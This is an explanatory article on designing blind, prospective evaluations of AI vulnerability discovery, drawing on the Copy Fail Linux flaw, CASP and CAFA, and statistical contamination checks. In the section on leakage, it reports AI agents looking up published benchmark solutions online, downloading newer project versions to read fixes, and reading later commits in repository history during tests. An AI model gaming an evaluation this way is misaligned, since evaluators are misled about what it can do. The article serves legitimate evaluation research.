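# Testing whether AI can find unknown software vulnerabilities: blind, forward-looking evaluations that training data cannot spoil

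## How vulnerabilities become public and how a model can come to know them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to do something the program should not allow, such as reading another user's files or taking over the machine. People have traditionally found vulnerabilities by reading code and by feeding programs malformed input until something crashes. AI models now do the same work, and in 2026 they find real vulnerabilities in large numbers. Anthropic has reported many that its Mythos models found. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, a significant fraction of reports to the security team of Linux, the widely used open-source operating system, come from AI-assisted code reviews. Many of those reports are poor, but good ones are frequent enough that several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

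Models can already find unknown software vulnerabilities, but it is hard to measure how well a particular model does it and whether next year's model does it better. Giving a model the old version of a program to see whether it finds a vulnerability that somebody has already found is an unreliable test, because people write about vulnerabilities after they find them. A model that read the write-up in training can give the right answer without finding the flaw itself.

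### One vulnerability, from commit to write-up

Most open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, which stores the current version of the files and every past version. Developers change the code through commits. Each commit records which lines changed, who changed them and when, and includes a short message explaining why. Anyone can download the whole history.

*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the vulnerability of the same name to three changes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2011 developers added a cryptographic routine that used its caller's output buffer as scratch space, which did no harm at the time. In 2015 they let ordinary programs reach the kernel's cryptographic code and pass it file contents by reference, without copying them. In 2017 a developer made the code use a single buffer for input and output, as an optimization. After that, the scratch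 write could land in the kernel's in-memory copy of a file the user could only read, and any local user could use that to take full control of the machine. Nobody connected the three changes until almost nine years after the last one.

The flawed code was public all that time and was presumably in the training data of any model trained on the kernel's source. This does not spoil a test as long as the model has not also learned that the code is wrong, where it is wrong, or why. In 2026 this information became public piece by piece.

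| Date (2026) | Event | Text that became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 March | The finders report the flaw privately to the kernel security team | None |
| 1 April | The fix enters the main kernel repository | The changed code, and a message that names the 2017 commit and the reporter but not a security problem |
| 14 April | A user asks on a public mailing list about a difference between two versions of the fix | The same message again, with a question about the code |
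| 22 April | The kernel's CVE team assigns CVE-2026-31431 | A statement that the change resolves a vulnerability, with the affected versions |
| 25 April | The CVE team scores its severity at 7.8 out of 10 | A rationale that guesses at the consequences |
| 29 April | The finders publish | The cause, the history and a working exploit |

The embargo is the period of secrecy between a private report and publication, and its length depends on the project. The Linux kernel's developers will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to the kernel documentation. Stanley (2026), a coordinator for several large projects that allow at most 90 days, writes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their processes are close to being overwhelmed by the current number of reports. The kernel's developers have largely given up on secrecy for bugs found with AI.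 Under their current rules, reporters should treat any such bug as public and withhold only the input that triggers it, because other people are probably finding it too.

The fix for Copy Fail was public four weeks before the explanation. Walter (2026) quotes the whole commit message in *6.18.22*, the mailing-list question of 14 April, and a reader would take the change for a simplification. Openwall, which hosts the mailing list where Linux distributions receive early warnings, notes that the first public posting of a fix often does not reveal its relevance to security. A careful reader can still work it out. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* recounts how, in May 2026, a developer accidentally broke the embargo on another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, five days early after spotting the problem in a public commit.

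A CVE number is an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that the MITRE corporation maintains. The date on an entry can fall before or after the vulnerability became public, so an evaluator would be mistaken to treat it as the date of disclosure. The Linux kernel team automatically assigns numbers only after a fix has reached a stable release, according to the kernel documentation's *CVEs* page, so the number normally comes after the public fix. Elsewhere, a vendor or researcher can reserve a number while the details stay private. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US government builds on top of the CVE catalogue, lists this state as "reserved" on its *Vulnerability Status* page. Sometimes an advisory comes out while the catalogue entry is still empty, which the CVE program calls "Reserved but Public", according to NVD's *CVE FAQs*.

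The Linux kernel's team gives a CVE number to almost any bugfix that might conceivably affect security, so having a number does not show that a flaw matters. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, a post to the public security list oss-security, counted 168 kernel vulnerabilities that the team scored on the same Saturday as Copy Fail, with scores from 7.1 to 9.8. Nothing in the rationale for Copy Fail's score set it apart. It mentioned forged data and kernel crashes, but not that an ordinary user could take over the machine. The finders say on their site, Copy Fail, that they held back the exploit for a month while distributions prepared patches, but Solar Designer thinks the distributions never got a usable warning.

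This makes it hard to say when Copy Fail became public. A model whose training data ended on 15 April could have been trained on the fix and the name of the commit that introduced the flaw, but not on any statement that the fix concerned security. An evaluator using the CVE date would count Copy Fail as unseen by that model, while one using the date of the fix would not. The cautious choice is the date when any text about the flaw or its fix first became public.

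### Proofs of concept and sanitizers

Anyone can claim to have found a vulnerability, so maintainers ask for a proof of concept, which is an input or small program that triggers the flaw. It need not do any damage. A file that crashes a browser is a proof of concept, while an exploit goes further and gives the attacker something, such as the ability to run commands.

Proofs of concept also make automatic grading possible. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, by a team at Anthropic (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models could build attacks from published Firefox fixes. The grader ran each submitted file against builds of Firefox's JavaScript engine from before and after the fix, and counted the file only if it crashed the old build but not the new one. This rules out crashes from an unrelated bug that both builds share.

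Crashes alone are an unreliable signal, because a program can read or write the wrong memory and keep running. Sanitizers address this by watching a program as it runs and reporting incorrect behaviour at the moment it occurs. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018) uses this to distinguish them from tools that only read the code. The best known is AddressSanitizer, which Clang's *AddressSanitizer* page describes as a memory error detector. The compiler inserts checks that catch accesses beyond the end of a buffer, uses of memory that the program has already released, and several related errors. These checks typically slow the program to half its normal speed.

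A sanitizer detects only the kinds of error it was built to detect. Copy Fail is a logic flaw that puts stray bytes into memory the kernel has properly allocated for a different purpose, so a memory error detector would probably not have reported it. An evaluation that accepts only sanitizer reports as proof will therefore miss a class of vulnerability that includes one of the most serious Linux flaws of the year.

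### How the answer reaches the model

Leakage is any way a model gets the answer to a test without doing the work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, distinguishes two kinds. Training data contamination means that the test material was in the data the model learned from. Solution contamination occurs during the test, when an agent (a model that can run commands and use tools) gets information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. The two kinds need different remedies. CAISI points out that an agent can look up the answer to a benchmark released after the model, so new questions do not prevent solution contamination if the agent can reach the internet.

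The most familiar route is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text and code, much of it from the web. Text about vulnerabilities is repetitive. The commit message for the Copy Fail fix appears in the main repository, in the stable branches, in Walter's question and in the CVE announcement. Schaumann (2026) posted it again to oss-security on the day of disclosure, in *CVE-2026-31431*. That post also included the commit that introduced the flaw, an explanation, and links to the fixes and the proof of concept, so a model that had learned that one page would have the complete answer.

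Developers then train the model further on demonstrations, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks whose results a program can check. These later stages can draw on newer material than pretraining did. Past vulnerabilities make convenient tasks because the fix supplies the correct answer. If a developer's stated training cutoff describes only the pretraining data, the model may still have learned about a vulnerability disclosed after that date.

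The remaining ways a model can learn of a vulnerability arise during the test, and the most obvious is internet access. CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations and found agents looking up published solutions to Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles. Across 40 puzzles, it confirmed three cases by OpenAI's GPT-5, one by the older o3, and none by the other models. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair old bugs in real projects, CAISI had left the internet on so that agents could install the software they needed. In two cases, o3 used it to download a newer version of the project and read the project's fix for the bug. These numbers are small, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and the two that found answers online were among the more capable.

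Even without a network connection, a model can find the answer if the target contains it. A copied repository includes its history, and that history includes the fix unless the evaluator removes the later commits. CAISI saw Anthropic's Opus 4 search a project's history and read commits from after the bug it was supposed to repair, though it did not read the actual solution. In another case, CAISI had left the solution to a puzzle in a configuration file, and agents found it. References to patches are just as dangerous. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* page shows that the CVE record for Copy Fail links to the fixing commits and the exploit code.

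In the Firefox experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested how much a patch reveals about the flaw it fixes. They gave the models the changed lines, the name of the component and a severity rating, with no description of the flaw and no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview produced working proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 vulnerabilities, the first in about 12 minutes. The input identified each patch as a security fix, which an unlabelled commit does not. Even so, if a model has access to a patch, an evaluator should treat the vulnerability as already disclosed to the model.

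Hints in the prompt are easier to overlook, because the evaluator writes them on purpose. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 14 flaws in web applications, with and without a description of the flaw. They report both results relative to a third system, and multiplying the two ratios suggests that the description made the agent about 3.6 times as likely to succeed within five attempts. Copy Fail was also found with the help of hints. The finders' AI tool, Xint Code, reported the flaw after a scan of about an hour, but the researcher Taeyang Lee had already suspected that this part of the kernel mishandled file contents passed by reference. The prompt included his observation and pointed the tool at the right directory. This is a sensible way to look for bugs, but in a test of what the model can find alone,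 it would have given away a good part of the answer.

The last route is through the developer's own servers. Most leading models are available only over a network connection to the company that made them, so the evaluator has to send the target to that company's servers, which also handle the model's findings. If the company keeps this data and trains on it, the model under test gains nothing, but its successor might already know the vulnerabilities, so the test can be relied on as secret for only one generation of models.

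### Three meanings of "zero-day"

Researchers often describe a test as free of leakage by saying that it uses zero-day vulnerabilities. They do not all mean the same thing.

In security work, a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Xiao and colleagues use the word this way and contrast zero-days with N-days, which are already public although some users have not installed the fix. By this definition, Copy Fail stopped being a zero-day on 23 March, when the maintainers received the report, and became an N-day the following month. In between, only a few people knew about it.

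In their 2024 experiment, Zhu and colleagues called vulnerabilities "zero-day" because they were published after the stated knowledge cutoff of the GPT-4 version under test. All 14 had CVE numbers and publication dates between February and May 2024, so the maintainers and everyone else could read about them. The paper also defines the term as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the software, and elsewhere applies it to any test that leaves the vulnerability's description out of the prompt.

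*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications, uses "zero-day" in that weakest sense. It gives the agent the published description of each flaw in the "one-day" setting and withholds it in the "zero-day" setting. The flaws are the same in both, and all of them became public between 1 May and 14 June 2024. If a model's training data runs past that June, the model may still have seen the descriptions in training, even though the "zero-day" setting keeps them out of the prompt.

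If a model finds published flaws that the prompt does not describe, that is therefore weak evidence that it can find flaws nobody has described. From here on, "zero-day" means a flaw unknown to the maintainers, unless noted otherwise.

### Prospective and blind

Two older terms from experimental science are more precise. An evaluation is prospective if the model's answers are final before anyone involved knows the correct ones. It is blind if neither the model nor its operator can see the answer key during the work. The judging can also be blind, meaning that the judges do not know which model or person produced a finding.

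A test can be blind without being prospective. Suppose an evaluator in June 2026 tests a model whose training ended in January. The model gets the kernel as it stood in February, with no later history and no network connection. Copy Fail is public by June, but the model has no way to read about it. The result is only as reliable as the evaluator's information about the training data and the sealing of the test.

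Suppose that the evaluator had run the model on the same kernel in February and sealed its report. On 29 April, anyone could have compared the report with the published account. They would not have needed to trust a training cutoff, because no public text contained the answer when the model ran. The drawbacks are that the evaluator would have had to wait for publication, and that the report might list twenty other flaws that nobody had confirmed by April, some of them real.

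## How CASP tests predictions blind, and what carries over to software

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins once faced the same problem, because they tested their methods on structures that had already been published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this can bias predictions towards the known results even when researchers are careful. Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has addressed the problem with a blind test every two years. Its organisers collect predictions of unpublished structures, and independent scientists score them against the experimental results.

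A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to obtain. Finding the shape requires an experiment, usually X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy, which can take months or years. So for a while one laboratory knows a shape that CASP's organisers can ask everybody else to predict from the sequence.

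### From sequence to score

A round begins when laboratories offer structures that they have solved or expect to solve soon. According to *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025), 56 groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures for the sixteenth round (CASP16) in 2024. The organisers choose suitable proteins and publish their sequences. For CASP17, this year's round, they published sequences from late April to the end of July.

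Teams of human experts usually get two weeks for each protein and automatic servers get 72 hours, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. The organisers' computer sends the sequence straight to each server, which has to answer without human help. Separate results for the two groups therefore show what a program can do alone and what it can do with expert help. A team may submit up to five predicted structures per protein. CASP's *Registration Instructions* discourage people from entering under several names, which would give them extra attempts.

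The organisers also decide what to reveal besides the sequence. Many proteins work as complexes of several chains, and until 2022 CASP told participants how many copies of each chain a complex contained. In practice, researchers often do not know this number. In 2024 the organisers withheld it for most complexes, collected predictions, then revealed it and collected predictions again. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that for about 70% of the targets many groups worked out the right number by themselves, usually from related complexes. In CASP17 the organisers initially withheld the number for every protein target.

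The usual score for a single chain, GDT_TS, compares the position of each amino acid's central carbon atom in the prediction with its position in the experimental structure, after a program has laid one over the other. If P_d is the percentage of these atoms that lie within d ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction with 40% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 75. In 2020, when the AI system AlphaFold2 entered, the median of the best scores passed 90.

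Independent assessors interpret the scores. They may not compete in the category they judge (CASP, 2026), and they see the results without the teams' names (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024*, 2025). For the hardest proteins of the 2006 round, GDT_TS scores were good enough to produce a shortlist, but the assessors had to look at the predicted structures to rank them. In this year's results, released in Rome at the end of November, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places with a program that runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks among their candidates (Mao and Yang, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 2026).

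### How the structures stay secret

Once the organisers accept a protein, the laboratory must keep all information about the protein's structure private. The CASP call for targets rules out papers, preprints, releases in the public archive and conference materials until the prediction phase ends. CASP's *Target Submission Instructions* also mention pictures on web pages. A laboratory that writes to the organisers directly must be able to withhold the structure for at least four weeks.

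An easier way is through the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit their structures. A depositor can mark an entry as a CASP target, and the archive then notifies the organisers and withholds the structure for eight weeks. *Call for Targets*, from the archive's Japanese branch, PDBj, confirms this period. The laboratory still has to watch what it publishes elsewhere, because wwPDB, the consortium that runs the archive, counts a preprint that cites an entry's number as a publication and normally releases a structure on hold when it finds one.

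CASP depends on this arrangement for its supply of targets. In the early rounds the organisers asked laboratories for targets one by one. Each could typically offer a single protein, and some did not solve theirs in time. For the 2006 round the archive agreed to hold structures for three weeks if they came from the largest contributors, which were centres that solved proteins in bulk. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reports that the centres had solved every held structure beforehand, that leaks became rare after a bad round in 2004, and that the organisers reached their old goal of 100 targets for the first time. Without a hold, a laboratory with a finished structure would have to choose between helping CASP and depositing normally, and the organisers would have to rely on unfinished experiments, some of which fail.

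CASP still loses some targets. In 2006 the organisers cancelled four of 104 because information came out early, after an automatic system that tracked newly released structures flagged the problem, according to *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*. In 2018 they lost eight of 75, some to early release and some because there was no structure to score predictions against, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*. In 2022 they lost five of 98, all for lack of a structure, according to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*.

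Targets have since become harder to find for a different reason. AlphaFold now predicts most ordinary proteins well, so the organisers want ones on which AlphaFold 3 struggles, and they say this makes good sets harder to get. The first sixteen rounds used 1,300 targets, about 80 per round. In 2024 two drug companies, Roche and Idorsia, helped by supplying 233 unpublished complexes of proteins with drug-like molecules.

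By the definitions given earlier, CASP is always blind but only sometimes prospective. Sometimes a laboratory has already solved the structure, so somebody knows the answer while the teams are working. This does little harm, because those people neither compete nor judge. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* credits part of CASP's success to its insistence on "true predictions rather than blinded post-dictions". Predicting a structure that has been solved but not released has nearly all the benefit of a true prediction, as long as the structure stays secret.

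### A weekly test and a five-year one

Two related experiments get their answers in other ways. CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn), running since 2012, does not need special cooperation from laboratories. Each week, the Protein Data Bank publishes the sequences of its coming entries on Saturday and their structures at 00:00 UTC on Wednesday. In between, CAMEO sends the interesting sequences to registered servers, which must submit predictions before the structures appear. All servers get a target at the same time, so they all have the same published material to draw on. Over 76 weeks to June 2025, CAMEO selected 12,205 targets from 23,629 new entries (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Single Chains*), compared with about a hundred targets in a CASP round.

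With so many targets, Robin and colleagues could check how performance depended on a model's training data. They ran AlphaFold 3 as a baseline on proteins with drug-like molecules attached. It placed about 40% of the molecules correctly, well below its published result on an existing benchmark, and it did better the more a target resembled structures available for its training. Docking programs that calculate from physics showed the same trend, so familiar cases are probably easier for any method, and the correlation cannot show whether memorization also helped AlphaFold 3.

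A blind test ensures that a model has not seen the answer, but the model may still have seen a close relative of it. CASP has long dealt with this by sorting its targets by whether a similar structure is already public. The distinction matters a great deal for RNA, another kind of chain molecule, where nearly all the 2024 predictions were poor if no related structure existed. Miao (2026) calls data leakage "a real AI-era risk" in *RNA Puzzles*, a set of slides on a similar series of blind tests for RNA.

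CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, tests predictions of what proteins do rather than what shape they have, and often nobody knows the answer when the predictions come in. For the second round, the organisers published 100,816 sequences in September 2013, closed submissions in January 2014 and waited until September 2014. They then scored the methods on whichever proteins had gained experimental results in the meantime. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* warns that the set of scored proteins, and so the result, depends on when the organisers stop waiting. The organisers should fix that date in advance, because they could otherwise easily choose one that flatters the results.

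The wait in the fourth round was five years, the longest so far. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) compared 148 methods from 70 groups and found that the rankings stayed stable over the years in the traditional tests, but were less stable for proteins that researchers already knew something about and later learned more about. Several methods from the two previous rounds still made the top ten in many comparisons.

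CAFA has a problem that CASP mostly avoids. If no experiment has confirmed a predicted function, the prediction may be wrong or may not have been tested. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction* describes how the organisers of the third round added experimental screens, which gave hundreds of genes new annotations.

### Putting a program in place of the protein

In a CASP for software, a program at a fixed version would serve as the sequence and its undisclosed vulnerabilities as the structure. The finders and maintainers who know about a flaw would replace the laboratory, and the embargo the hold. Copy Fail shows that this is at least conceivable. From 23 March to 1 April 2026, the kernel's security team knew about the flaw and no text about it was public. With the team's help, an evaluator could have given several models the current kernel, collected their findings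 within CASP's 72 hours, and scored them after publication on 29 April.

| CASP's safeguard | Counterpart for software | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions close before the answer is public | The evaluator freezes the model's findings before disclosure | Yes |
| Assessors do not compete and do not see names | Outside judges see findings without the model's name | Yes |
| Separate results for servers and experts | Separate results for a model alone and a model with a researcher | Yes |
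| At most five predictions | A limit on reports per target | Yes, with a higher limit |
| Two releases, with and without extra information | First the whole program, then the name of the component | Yes |
| Sorting by resemblance to known structures | Sorting by resemblance to published flaws | Partly: no comparable standard measure |
| Eight-week hold | The embargo | Partly: too short, and not the evaluator's to extend |
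| Tracking the archive for early releases | A search of commits, mailing lists and advisories | Needs a substitute |
| One experimental structure as the answer | Proofs of concept, and an incomplete answer key | Needs a substitute |
| Questions go to the participants' own machines | Targets go to the developer's machines | Needs a substitute |

Some of the safeguards that carry over need small changes. AI models have recognisable writing styles, so judges should get each finding in a fixed form, with the location, the cause and a proof of concept. Without a limit on reports, a model could list every suspicious function in a program and be sure of including the right one, but a limit of five would be too low because a large program may have dozens of real flaws.

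The second release would measure how much a hint helps, which vulnerability tests usually leave vague. Copy Fail's finders pointed their tool at the right directory. If they had first run it on the whole kernel, comparing the two runs would have shown how much their choice of directory contributed to the discovery.

CASP and CAFA also show how to compare this year's model with last year's. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare because the targets differ. Predictions of protein complexes improved a little between 2022 and 2024, but the assessor thought easier targets might explain some of the improvement. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore compare AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 on the same new targets. Evaluators of vulnerability discovery can likewise run the old model alongside the new one, as long as the old model's developer still offers it.

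#### An unknown number of flaws

A protein's experimental structure gives CASP a complete or nearly complete answer to compare predictions against. It can fall short because some proteins take several shapes and experiments have errors. In 2024, predictions helped one assessor suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. But the maximum score is still 100, so a prediction that scores 60 has missed something.

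Software has no such scale. Suppose an evaluator knows of five flaws in a program, and a model reports thirty, including three of the five. The model has found 60% of the known flaws. The other 27 reports could be real or mistaken, so until somebody checks them, the share of correct reports could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Even then, the evaluator won't know what share of all the program's flaws the model found. CAFA is the better comparison here because proteins, too, can have functions that nobody has confirmed.

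A model's output is easier to check in software than in CASP. Nobody can tell whether a predicted structure is right until the experiment is done, but a working proof of concept shows immediately that a flaw is real. For flaws that can be demonstrated this way, an evaluator needs an answer key only to judge what the model missed.

Software also differs from CASP in where the answers come from. A crystallographer's measurement does not depend on which prediction methods are popular. A vulnerability becomes known because someone looked in that place, and the people looking increasingly use the same AI models that an evaluator would want to test. An answer key made from recent discoveries will probably contain too many of the flaws these models find easily and too few of the ones they miss, which would make a tested model look better than it is.

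#### Public code and private answers

CASP publishes its protein sequences, so public code is not in itself an objection to a software target. The problem is that the code is enough to find the flaw, so anyone in the world may already have found it, whether or not they told anyone. By contrast, few laboratories are likely to be solving the same protein in the same month.

CASP's organisers can also watch a single archive, through which nearly all structures pass, and cancel a target when a matching structure appears. Software fixes reach the public through thousands of repositories, and many, like the one for Copy Fail, do not mention security. An evaluator therefore has to search for prior art, which takes more work than watching one archive and will sometimes miss a fix that was already public.

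#### The danger of holding the answer key

If a structure leaks early, CASP loses a target, but a leaked list of unfixed vulnerabilities would let attackers break into the machines of everyone who runs the software. An evaluator also cannot ask for a CASP-style hold, because extending an embargo by eight weeks would leave users exposed during that time, whereas holding a structure in the archive for eight weeks only delays a publication.

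The test would have to fit within the embargo that maintainers already allow. The Linux kernel's usual limit of seven days leaves room for a 72-hour test of an automatic system but not for CASP's two-week window. The kernel's developers now treat bugs found with AI as public, so fewer flaws are embargoed as AI finds more bugs. Maintainers would also have to tell another party about the flaw, which they have little reason to do.

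Even the choice of target can be a hint. A published sequence doesn't reveal the protein's shape, but a request to examine one small component of a browser suggests that something is wrong with it. The evaluator can avoid this hint by using whole programs or by mixing in components with no known flaw.

An evaluator can run a safer test by not keeping a list of unfixed flaws in real software. The test can use flaws that a company found and fixed in its own private code, much as Roche gave CASP unpublished structures from its drug research, or flaws planted in software that nobody runs. CAFA's approach needs no answer key at the start, because the evaluator seals the model's findings and waits for later events to confirm them. Any real flaws among the sealed findings are still dangerous, so the evaluator has to report them to the maintainers.

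#### The developer's view of the test

CASP has always let contestants see its questions. Its organisers send sequences directly to servers that the contestants run, and rely on a short deadline and on trust that no human steps in. This is safe because a sequence reveals little without its structure, and because a target has no further use as a test once its structure is public.

When an AI model runs on its developer's machines, the developer learns more, because it receives the model's findings along with the code. An evaluator should therefore use a private target once and then treat it as public, unless the model runs on machines the evaluator controls or the developer has agreed not to keep any of the data. If the target is ordinary open-source software, the developer already had the code, so the evaluator only has to protect the list of findings.

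## How to detect that a model remembers an answer

CASP does not have to check whether its contestants remember the answers, because the answers are unpublished when the predictions come in. Most tests of vulnerability discovery use flaws that are already public, so the evaluator has to find out whether the model is recalling them. Occasionally the model's output makes this obvious. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes asking Anthropic's model to attack known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. In a few cases, such as CVE-2024-1086, the model referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

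A model can also use what it remembers without mentioning it, so evaluators have devised indirect tests. Their job is harder because the amount a model remembers varies. It may have learned the exact lines of a fix, or only that a certain file once had a flaw, which is still a considerable help in a large program.

### Success before and after the cutoff

The most common check compares a model's success on vulnerabilities disclosed before its training cutoff with its success on later ones. A model that remembers the older ones should do better on them.

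Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this check on *SEC-bench*, their benchmark of 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and must produce either a proof of concept or a patch. For each of two models, they drew 15 vulnerabilities from before the model's cutoff and 15 from after it.

| Model and task | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
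| GPT-4o, proof of concept | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 0 of 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, proof of concept | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, patch | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, patch | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |

Each difference between the scores before and after the cutoff amounts to one task, and the differences are not all in the same direction. Lee and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.27), but a test on so few tasks was very unlikely to find one. When they ran a third model, o3-mini, five times on a larger set of 80 tasks, its success rate had a standard deviation of 7.9 points between runs, which is more than the 6.7 points that one task in 15 represents. Claude 3 Haiku's score on proofs of concept could not have fallen after the cutoff, because it was zero before.

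Lee and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities by the date each CVE number was reserved, which can be earlier or later than the date the flaw became public. Some flaws in the "before" group may therefore still have been secret at the cutoff, and a model may have seen some in the "after" group. Both errors would make a real gap between the groups look smaller.

Some checks rely mainly on the score after the cutoff. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms in the output of automatic code scanners. Its main benchmark is public and written in Java. As a check, Xiong and Zhang took 50 warnings from versions of five C and C++ projects released 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff, and two people labelled them by hand. The agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms. With so few cases, its true rate could be from about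 78% to 99%, but this is good evidence that the agent can do the work without remembering the answers. The result does not show how much memory contributed to the Java scores, because the languages, the projects and probably the difficulty differ.

The same caution applies when performance drops. *What Do They Fix?* (2025) tests a tool that uses a language model to sort security patches by the kind of memory bug they fix. The tool did moderately worse on patches from after the model's training cutoff, and the paper attributes the remaining performance to the tool's design rather than to memorization. That may be right for the newer patches, but the drop could have occurred because the model had not memorized their answers, because they were harder, or both. The comparison cannot distinguish between these causes.

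*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated attacks on web applications, split the scores of nine models by cutoff and found no consistent advantage for older vulnerabilities across its stages. Within two stages, though, the gap was in the same direction for all nine models. They scored higher on the older group when listing a target's weaknesses, by 0.10 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower on it when writing working exploits, by 0.29 to 0.75. Differences in difficulty probably account for much of this result.

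The difference in results more likely comes from the kinds of weakness in each group, since having read about a vulnerability should not make a model so much worse at exploiting it. Besides vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff, the newer group includes 83 weaknesses that are undisclosed or have no CVE number, such as weak passwords. The models searched the web for weaknesses, and a flaw with a CVE number is easier to look up, but a weak password is probably easier to exploit than a subtle error in the code. Because of these differences, comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of memory.

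### Correcting for difficulty

A second model can show how much of the gap comes from difficulty. Suppose that model A may have learned about the old vulnerabilities but not the new ones, and that model B's training ended before either group became public. If A_old is the share of the old group that A solves, and so on, the estimated leakage is

L = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

A's gap reflects both memory and the difference in difficulty between the old and new tasks. B cannot remember either group, so its gap reflects only difficulty. Suppose A solves 70% of the old tasks and 50% of the new ones, while B solves 45% and 40%. A's gap is 20 points and B's is 5, so L is 15 points.

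Economists call this calculation difference in differences. It assumes that, without leakage, moving from the old tasks to the new ones would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That is plausible for models of about equal ability but doubtful otherwise. Suppose B had solved only 10% of the old tasks and 5% of the new ones. L would still be 15 points, but B would have solved twice the share of old tasks, which suggests a large difference in difficulty. If we assume instead that the easier tasks multiply both models' odds of success by the same factor, A would have solved about 68% of the old tasks without remembering any of them, which leaves 2 points for memory. In the original example, both methods give 15 points.

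This matters in practice because B's training must have ended earlier, so B is usually the weaker model. An evaluator can give B more attempts at each task to bring its success rate closer to A's, and should calculate L with and without the extra attempts. If the two results disagree, the models are too different for the correction to be reliable.

The test also needs enough new vulnerabilities. PentestEval's models include GPT-3.5, whose cutoff is September 2021, and Claude 3.7, whose cutoff is October 2024, so GPT-3.5 could serve as B. Of the benchmark's 208 public CVEs, 123 came out between the two cutoffs and would form the old group, but only 13 came out after October 2024 and would form the new group.

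### How many tasks the comparison needs

To compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, and reliably detect a gap of size d, an evaluator needs roughly this many tasks in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. When success rates are near 50%, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so detecting a 10-point gap requires n = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 390 tasks per group. If the evaluator tests only whether the model did better on the old tasks, about 310 per group are enough.

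| Gap to detect | Tasks per group, near 50% success |
| --- | --- |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 20 points | 98 |
| 50 points | 16 |

SEC-bench has 200 vulnerabilities, but its contamination check used 15 in each group, so it could reliably detect only a gap of around 50 points and could easily have missed a 25-point gap.

L is noisier than a raw gap because it combines four success rates. Some of that noise cancels because both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Detecting a leak of 10 points would take about 780 tasks per group if the two models' results were uncorrelated, but a correlation of 0.5 would bring that back down to about 390.

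Running each task many times does not replace having more tasks. Ten runs on one vulnerability improve the estimate of the model's chance of finding it, but provide little information about the rest of the group.

### Asking for the answer without the code

A more direct approach is to ask for the answer without showing the model the code. Xiong and Zhang did this with their Java benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small programs, 51.6% of which contain a deliberate flaw. They gave each model only a program's name, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would have done as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

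This is good evidence that the models could not recite the list of answers by number. They might still recognise a program when they read its code, which contains far more identifying detail than a serial number.

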